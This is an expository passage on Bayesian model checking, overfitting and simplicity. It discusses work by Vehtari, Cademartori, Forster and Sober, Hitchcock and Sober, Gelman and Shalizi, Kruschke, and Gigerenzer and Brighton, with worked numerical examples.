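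Data can strongly favour one theory over another even when both are badly wrong. In an invented example, readings come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an analyst compares two theories that have the correct variance but means of 3 and −3.1. Each reading $y$ adds $6.1y + 0.305$ to the log odds in favour of the theory with mean 3. With 100 readings, the odds exceed a million to one for one theory or the other in about five samples out of six, and in nearly a third of samples they favour the theory that is farther from the truth. With 10,000 readings, the odds almost always favour the theory with mean 3, and the analyst becomes nearly certain of a mean three standard deviations from the true one.

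A predictive check would catch this, because the average of 100 readings will be near 0, while the favoured theory predicts 3, give or take 0.1. A relative score can't reveal that all the candidates are bad, so Vehtari discards models that fail such checks before comparing the rest. If there is no clear winner after allowing for the uncertainty in cross-validation, he averages the models by stacking. Cross-validation needs larger differences to tell models apart than a direct look at the posterior for $\beta$ does, which Vehtari calls "the price we pay for not trusting any model".

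### The cost of expanding a model after a failed check

When a model fails a check, analysts usually add parameters until it passes. Cademartori asks how this affects what they can learn from the model. He distinguishes *identifiability*, how much the data narrow down the parameters, from *falsifiability*, how easily a poor fit can be detected. He measures the loss of falsifiability by how far, on average, the distributions given by plausible parameter values lie from the averaged prediction. When they lie far from it, a check of the averaged prediction can miss a poor fit that checking each distribution would show.

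His smallest example has two readings with noise variance 1. The base model has one predictor with values $(0, 1)$ and coefficient $\beta_1$, so it fixes the mean of the first reading at zero. The expanded model adds a second predictor, and the effect of adding it depends on how strongly the two are correlated. The figures below assume independent normal priors with standard deviation 10.

| Model | Correlation of predictors | Posterior standard deviation of $\beta_1$ | Predictive variance of the first reading |
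|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Two predictors | 0 | 1.0 | 1.99 |
| Two predictors | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.91 |
| Two predictors | 0.99 | 5.0 | 1.50 |
| Two predictors | 1 | 7.1 | 1.00 |

Suppose the first reading is 4. Under the base model, a value that large has a probability of about 0.00003, so the model clearly fails the check. If the new predictor is uncorrelated with the old one, the expanded model moves its mean to about 3.96 and passes, and it would have passed just as easily if the reading had been −4 or 40. The analyst still knows $\beta_1$ well but can no longer use the first reading to detect misfit. If the predictors are identical, the expanded model fails exactly as the base model did, and the analyst can't separate the two coefficients using the data.

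Cademartori's main theorem extends this pattern to a broad class of models. As parameters are added, an upper bound on identifiability tends to fall and a lower bound on the loss of falsifiability tends to rise, and expansions that avoid one problem tend to worsen the other. These bounds may be loose, and the proof needs strong conditions, such as posteriors that are normal once there are enough repeated data. Cademartori doesn't expect every model to behave this way, though most of his examples do.

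One example has 20 groups with two measurements each. The simple model assumes that all the groups have the same mean, and the expanded model lets the means differ. On two of three simulated data sets, the posterior for the overall mean was about a third wider under the expanded model. On the third, it was more than twice as wide. The probability that the effect was too small to matter was between 2% and 10% under the simple model, and between 6% and just over 30% under the expanded one. The expanded model is more believable, but its estimate of the quantity of interest is less precise.

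The trade-off weakens when the prior links the parameters to one another, even if it constrains each one only weakly. Cademartori cites earlier work on regressions with many coefficients, where priors of this kind often make the coefficients easier to determine.

Looking at the p-value for each posterior draw can recover some of the lost power to detect failure. Cademartori tried this on a forecasting model for US presidential elections, whose simulated polls varied much more in the last ten days than the real ones did. He added a mechanism for *herding*, in which pollsters shift their results towards the recent consensus, and the p-value rose to about 0.05. But the p-values for individual posterior draws were mostly lower, and the fit was best in draws where the pollsters' targets varied little. A new prior that tied each target to the polls of the preceding week raised the p-value to nearly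 0.3.

### Comparing two posteriors

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test for misfit that needs neither a chosen statistic nor a rival model. The test compares the predictions of the ordinary posterior with those of the predictively oriented posterior, which scores the average of the members instead of each member separately. As data accumulate, the two predictions converge if the model is right, but not if some mixture of its members predicts better than any single one.

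They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, averaged over the observed inputs. To judge whether it is too large, they simulate new data sets from the fitted model, compute both posteriors for each, and see how large the difference gets when the model is true. The simulated fits overfit about as much as the real one, so overfitting alone shouldn't make the real difference look too large. A held-out score doesn't separate misfit from overfitting in this way.

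In simulated regressions, the test clearly detected a wrong curve. Its power rose with sample size and fell as the model gained parameters, so it is weakest for large models on small samples, where an analyst most needs help. The proof that it keeps to its stated false-alarm rate covers only regressions that are linear in their parameters, excludes Gaussian priors, and relies on a condition about convergence rates that nobody has yet verified.

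The simulations make the full test too slow for models that take a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues tried comparing the two posteriors by eye. They used an artificial example of seismic tomography, which reconstructs the speed of waves underground from their travel times, and estimated the speed in 441 grid cells from 256 travel times between 16 sensors. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the sensor positions were correct. They differed visibly when the positions were wrong, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. Producing both took about twice the computation of producing one.

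The comparison can't detect misfit that averaging doesn't reduce, such as the earlier normal model's assumption of a variance of 1 when the true variance is 1/4. Checking the sample variance would reveal that error with a few dozen readings.

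## Is a simple false model ever the better guide?

An analyst who finds misfit still has to decide whether to keep using the model. In the earlier polynomial example, the true curve was a quartic, but a quadratic fitted to twelve points predicted better than a quartic fitted to the same points. Philosophers of science have asked whether a simpler theory's better predictions are a reason to think it is true.

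### Forster and Sober's argument

In a 1994 paper, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that a theory's simplicity can be evidence that it will predict accurately without being evidence that it is true. They were discussing the curve-fitting problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes as balancing a curve's fit to the data against its simplicity.

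1. Scientists compare families of curves, such as all straight lines and all parabolas, and predict with the best-fitting member of each.
2. A family's predictive accuracy is the log score that its best-fitting member would earn on new data from the same source, averaged over the samples that the source might have produced.
3. The score on the old data overstates this accuracy.
4. By Akaike's theorem, the basis of AIC, subtracting one unit per adjustable parameter corrects for this on average.
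5. If two families fit about equally well, the one with fewer parameters therefore has the higher estimated accuracy.

Suppose the noise level is known, and the total log score on the old data is −20.0 for the best line and −19.4 for the best parabola. The line has two parameters and the parabola has three, so subtracting one per parameter gives estimated scores on new data of −22.0 and −22.4. The line has the better estimate although it fits the old data worse.

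None of these steps uses the probability that a family contains the true curve. That probability can't be higher for lines than for parabolas, because every straight line is a parabola whose quadratic coefficient is zero. Anyone who chose a family by that probability alone would always choose the larger one.

No curve can have a better expected log score than the true one, so a false family can predict better than a true family only if its estimation error is lower. A high score is therefore evidence that the fitted curve is close to the true process, but not that the curve's family contains that process.

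### Which family does a curve belong to?

The best-fitting quartic belongs to the family of all quartics, which has six parameters if we count the noise level. It is also the only member of another family, which has no adjustable parameters. Akaike's correction is six units for the first family and zero for the second, so an analyst could seemingly avoid the penalty by treating the curve as the only member of its family.

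Forster and Sober discussed this problem themselves and answered, in essence, that we already know the second score is too high. Akaike's average runs over repeated samples with the family held fixed, but a one-curve family written down after seeing the data would be different in every sample. If an analyst fits the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, the total log score falls by one unit on average between old and new data. Calling the fitted mean a constant doesn't change that drop, though there would be no drop on average if the analyst had written down the same mean before seeing the data.

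Counting parameters doesn't favour smooth curves either. For any wiggly function $g(x)$, the family $y = g(x) + a + bx$ has two adjustable parameters, just as the family of straight lines does. If we measure $y - g(x)$ instead of $y$, its members are straight lines.

This is harmless if the analyst fixes $g$ in advance, because the data can then be used to choose between the two families. Suppose the truth is a line, and the part of $g$ that no line can match has a mean square equal to the noise variance. With twelve points, the wiggly family's log score is on average six units lower, and it scores higher in only about 4% of samples. Drawing $g$ through the observed points is a problem because it repeats the one-curve trick. But Akaike's theorem doesn't specify which families to write down beforehand. Analysts rely on background knowledge for that choice, and this knowledge probably deserves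 some of the credit that simplicity gets for good predictions.

The theorem's assumptions are a more serious limit. The theorem requires new data from the same source, a large sample and, as we saw with AIC, a family that contains the true process at least approximately. That last condition is awkward in an argument for using false families. The argument's first three steps don't depend on it, and an analyst can estimate the overstatement by cross-validation instead. But without that condition, the link between accuracy and the *number* of parameters is weaker, and the very large models discussed earlier weaken it further.

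### Does a theory that predicted the data deserve more trust?

If overfitting depends on how someone arrived at a theory, the theory's history may matter as well as its content. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, treat the dispute over prediction and accommodation as a question about overfitting. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator has all the data from the start and builds a theory to fit them.

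Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust than Annie's depends on what else we know. The theories' history makes no difference if the two scientists have proposed the same theory, or if we can compare the theories' AIC scores. But if we don't know what the theories are, or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit the first part of the data, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

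Annie can even do better than Penny. Suppose the true curve is a quadratic, and Penny fits a quadratic to 12 points while Annie fits one to 24. By the least-squares formula, Penny's excess error is $0.25\sigma^2$ and Annie's is $0.125\sigma^2$. If Annie fits a polynomial with twelve coefficients, her excess error rises to $0.5\sigma^2$. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a problem only when the method doesn't guard against overfitting. In a field where everyone uses cross-validation properly, learning that a scientist accommodated the data should therefore lower our trust very little.

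A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why correct predictions are persuasive. One person watches 99 coin tosses that come out in no apparent order, recites them, and forecasts heads on the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. We would trust only the second person's forecast of the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is 1 in $2^{99}$, so even if only one person in a billion could foresee coin tosses, the second person would be more than $10^{20}$ times as likely to have that ability as to have been lucky.

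Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. In this version, we trust both forecasts about equally. Lange thinks this is because we can see for ourselves that the sequence isn't arbitrary. This fits Hitchcock and Sober's view that history matters less when we can inspect the theory.

Building a hypothesis to fit data can also be entirely safe. In an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, someone averages a class's test scores and proposes that the class mean is that number, a hypothesis the data support as strongly as data can. Mayo contrasts this example with a study that compared many infant-training experiences with many later traits and found some high correlations. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated pairs at the 5% level, about five will look significant. A researcher who bases hypotheses on those five has selected them from a large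 set of candidates, as in the earlier problem of picking the best of many models.

Accommodation may have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who already holds a hypothesis can manipulate or invent data to fit it, whereas one who designs the hypothesis around existing data has less opportunity to do so. An outsider who worries more about fraud than overfitting might reasonably prefer accommodation. Dellsén accepts that prediction can have other advantages in the same case.

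### Learning that happens outside the model

Forster and Sober's method compares families that someone has already proposed. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) focus more on how scientists discover that they need a new family. They criticize the view that rational learning consists of starting with probabilities for a set of hypotheses and updating them by Bayes' rule.

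Gelman and Shalizi compare a scientist using a Bayesian agent to an employer who depends on an agent with different information and aims. The Bayesian agent is an idealised learner, often a piece of software, that is certain that some member of its model is exactly true. It can move probability between members but never outside them. Even if the truth lies outside the model, the agent gives probability zero to the data sets on which it would fail to find the truth. The scientist does not believe that any member is exactly true. Gelman and Shalizi say they have never seen a social-science model that comes close to containing the complete truth.

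Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would need to know how probable the data are under it, and there is no obvious way to calculate that for theories nobody has thought of. Gelman and Shalizi propose that the scientist step outside the model and compare its simulations with the data, which they call "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models".

Their example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the new model failed too, and they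 expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

Gelman and Shalizi also argue that scientists can reject a model without having a rival. By the early twentieth century, physicists knew from Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it. But Gelman and Shalizi don't reject models simply for being false, since enough data would refute any model in use. Checks are meant to find errors that would spoil the inferences the scientist cares about.

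In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013), the psychologist John Kruschke agrees that checks are essential but argues that the whole process can stay Bayesian. He fitted a straight line with normal noise to 50 simulated points that appeared to curve upwards, then defined a measure of curvature from four readings, the two at the ends and the two in the middle. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.116, which wouldn't lead most analysts to reject the line.

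Kruschke next fitted a larger model with a quadratic term and heavy-tailed noise. The estimated quadratic coefficient was 0.231, with a 95% interval from 0.201 to 0.258, so the curvature was clear. He concluded that analysts should build the suspected pattern into the model instead of using a p-value, because they can keep redefining the measure behind the p-value until they get the answer they want.

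The example is good evidence that a vague check can miss what a specific model finds, but weaker evidence against p-values in general. The measure used only four of the 50 points, and outliers had inflated the line's noise estimate, so a check that used more of the data might well have succeeded.

In practice the two sides are close, since Gelman and Shalizi also expand a model after a check fails. They differ over how to interpret the moment when the analyst first thinks of the quadratic term. Until then, curvature had a prior probability of zero in the model, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Kruschke notes that some theories in cognitive science describe perception as Bayesian inference over a vast stock of possible patterns, so noticing the curve might be Bayesian too, though he doesn't claim that it is. Even if it were, the inference would take place in the analyst's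 head and not in the model, so Gelman and Shalizi's point about the formal analysis would still hold.

The interval for the new coefficient is too narrow, as it is for any term chosen by looking at the data. This hardly matters here because the estimate is about 16 posterior standard deviations from zero.

### Simple rules that ignore information

The polynomial examples are artificial, but *Homo Heuristicus*, by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), reviews evidence that simple false models often beat more complex ones on real data too. The task is to use a list of yes-or-no cues to judge which of two objects ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate.

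One rule, *tallying*, counts the cues in favour of each object, giving every cue equal weight. Another, *take-the-best*, ranks the cues by how often each has pointed to the right object when the two objects differed on it. It then goes down the list to the first cue on which the present pair differ and decides on that cue alone.

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared both rules with multiple regression on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. They fitted each method to one part of the data and tested it on another. Regression got about 77% of comparisons right on the fitted data but only about 68% on the new data. Tallying fell from about 73% to 69%, and take-the-best from about 75% to 71%. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while the other two used 7.7. The experienced decision theorists whom the researchers asked to predict the result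 all expected take-the-best to do worse than regression, usually by five to ten percentage points.

Equal weights can predict better than regression in small samples. Suppose five uncorrelated cues each have variance 1, their true weights are 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the noise variance is 1. Giving every cue the same weight misses 0.10 of the signal variance but requires only one estimate, while regression requires five. With 20 observations, the excess error is 0.10 + 1/20 = 0.15 for equal weights and 5/20 = 0.25 for regression. Regression becomes better once there are more than 40 observations.

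In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues challenged take-the-best by testing it against a neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that predict from similar past cases. The task was to judge which of two cities has the larger population. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when it contained more. In 2006, Henry Brighton pointed out that Chater's group had tested the methods on all the cities, including those used for training, which favors methods that overfit. When Brighton tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

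Gigerenzer and Brighton found that the simple rule, take-the-best, predicts better in some environments than in others. They compared it with a "greedy" version that re-ranks the remaining cues after each selection to allow for overlap between cues. The greedy version predicted better in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, where take-the-best had no bias. Take-the-best predicted better in another, where every cue was as strongly related to the outcome as possible. Almost all of the difference in both cases came from variance. Both versions choose among the same orderings of the cues, so the advantage of take-the-best comes from choosing in a way that is less sensitive to chance patterns in the sample, not from having fewer candidates.

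The comparison with regression also leaves out an intermediate method, penalising differences between the weights. In the five-cue example with 20 observations, the best such penalty gives an excess error of about 0.12, lower than either equal weights or ordinary regression. However, an analyst has to find the right penalty strength, while equal weights need no tuning. The results are good evidence against unpenalised regression on small samples, but they don't show that ignoring information is better than giving it less weight.

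### When conditions change, or the question is about causes

Some philosophers hold that a theory with a long record of successful new predictions must be at least approximately true, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists counterexamples proposed by critics, including Ptolemy's astronomy and some of the assumptions Adams and Leverrier used to predict the position of Neptune, which astronomers did find.

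A simple false model can also predict better than a larger true one and still be a bad basis for action. Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, so dose and severity have a correlation of 0.9. The drug does nothing, and a patient's symptoms equal severity plus noise with variance 1. An analyst with records of 40 patients can predict symptoms from dose alone, or from dose, severity and nine irrelevant measurements. All the predictors have variance 1, and the nine irrelevant ones are uncorrelated with each other and with everything else. The least-squares formulas give the following results.

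| | Dose alone | All eleven inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Excess error, doctors choose doses as before | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Excess error, doses assigned at random | 1.86 | 0.51 |
| Average estimated effect of one unit of dose (true effect 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Typical standard error of that estimate | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The small model predicts better as long as doctors choose doses as before, because dose is then a good proxy for severity. If a hospital starts assigning doses at random, dose no longer indicates severity, and the small model's error becomes more than three times the large model's. The small model also implies that cutting doses would relieve symptoms, and its standard error makes this look nearly certain.

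A model with severity as its only input would predict better than both, and an analyst who compared enough models might find it. But if nobody had recorded severity, the dose-only model would predict as well as any model could from these records. It would also be accurate on held-out patients, so the analyst could not tell from its scores that the drug was useless.

Gelman and Shalizi report a case in which a simple model misstated an effect. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King were studying how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. They began with the usual model, which assumes that redistricting shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere and so benefits one party. Graphs showed that a state's earlier and later bias were much more strongly related in states that hadn't redistricted. Once they allowed for this, they found that redistricting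 mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favored.
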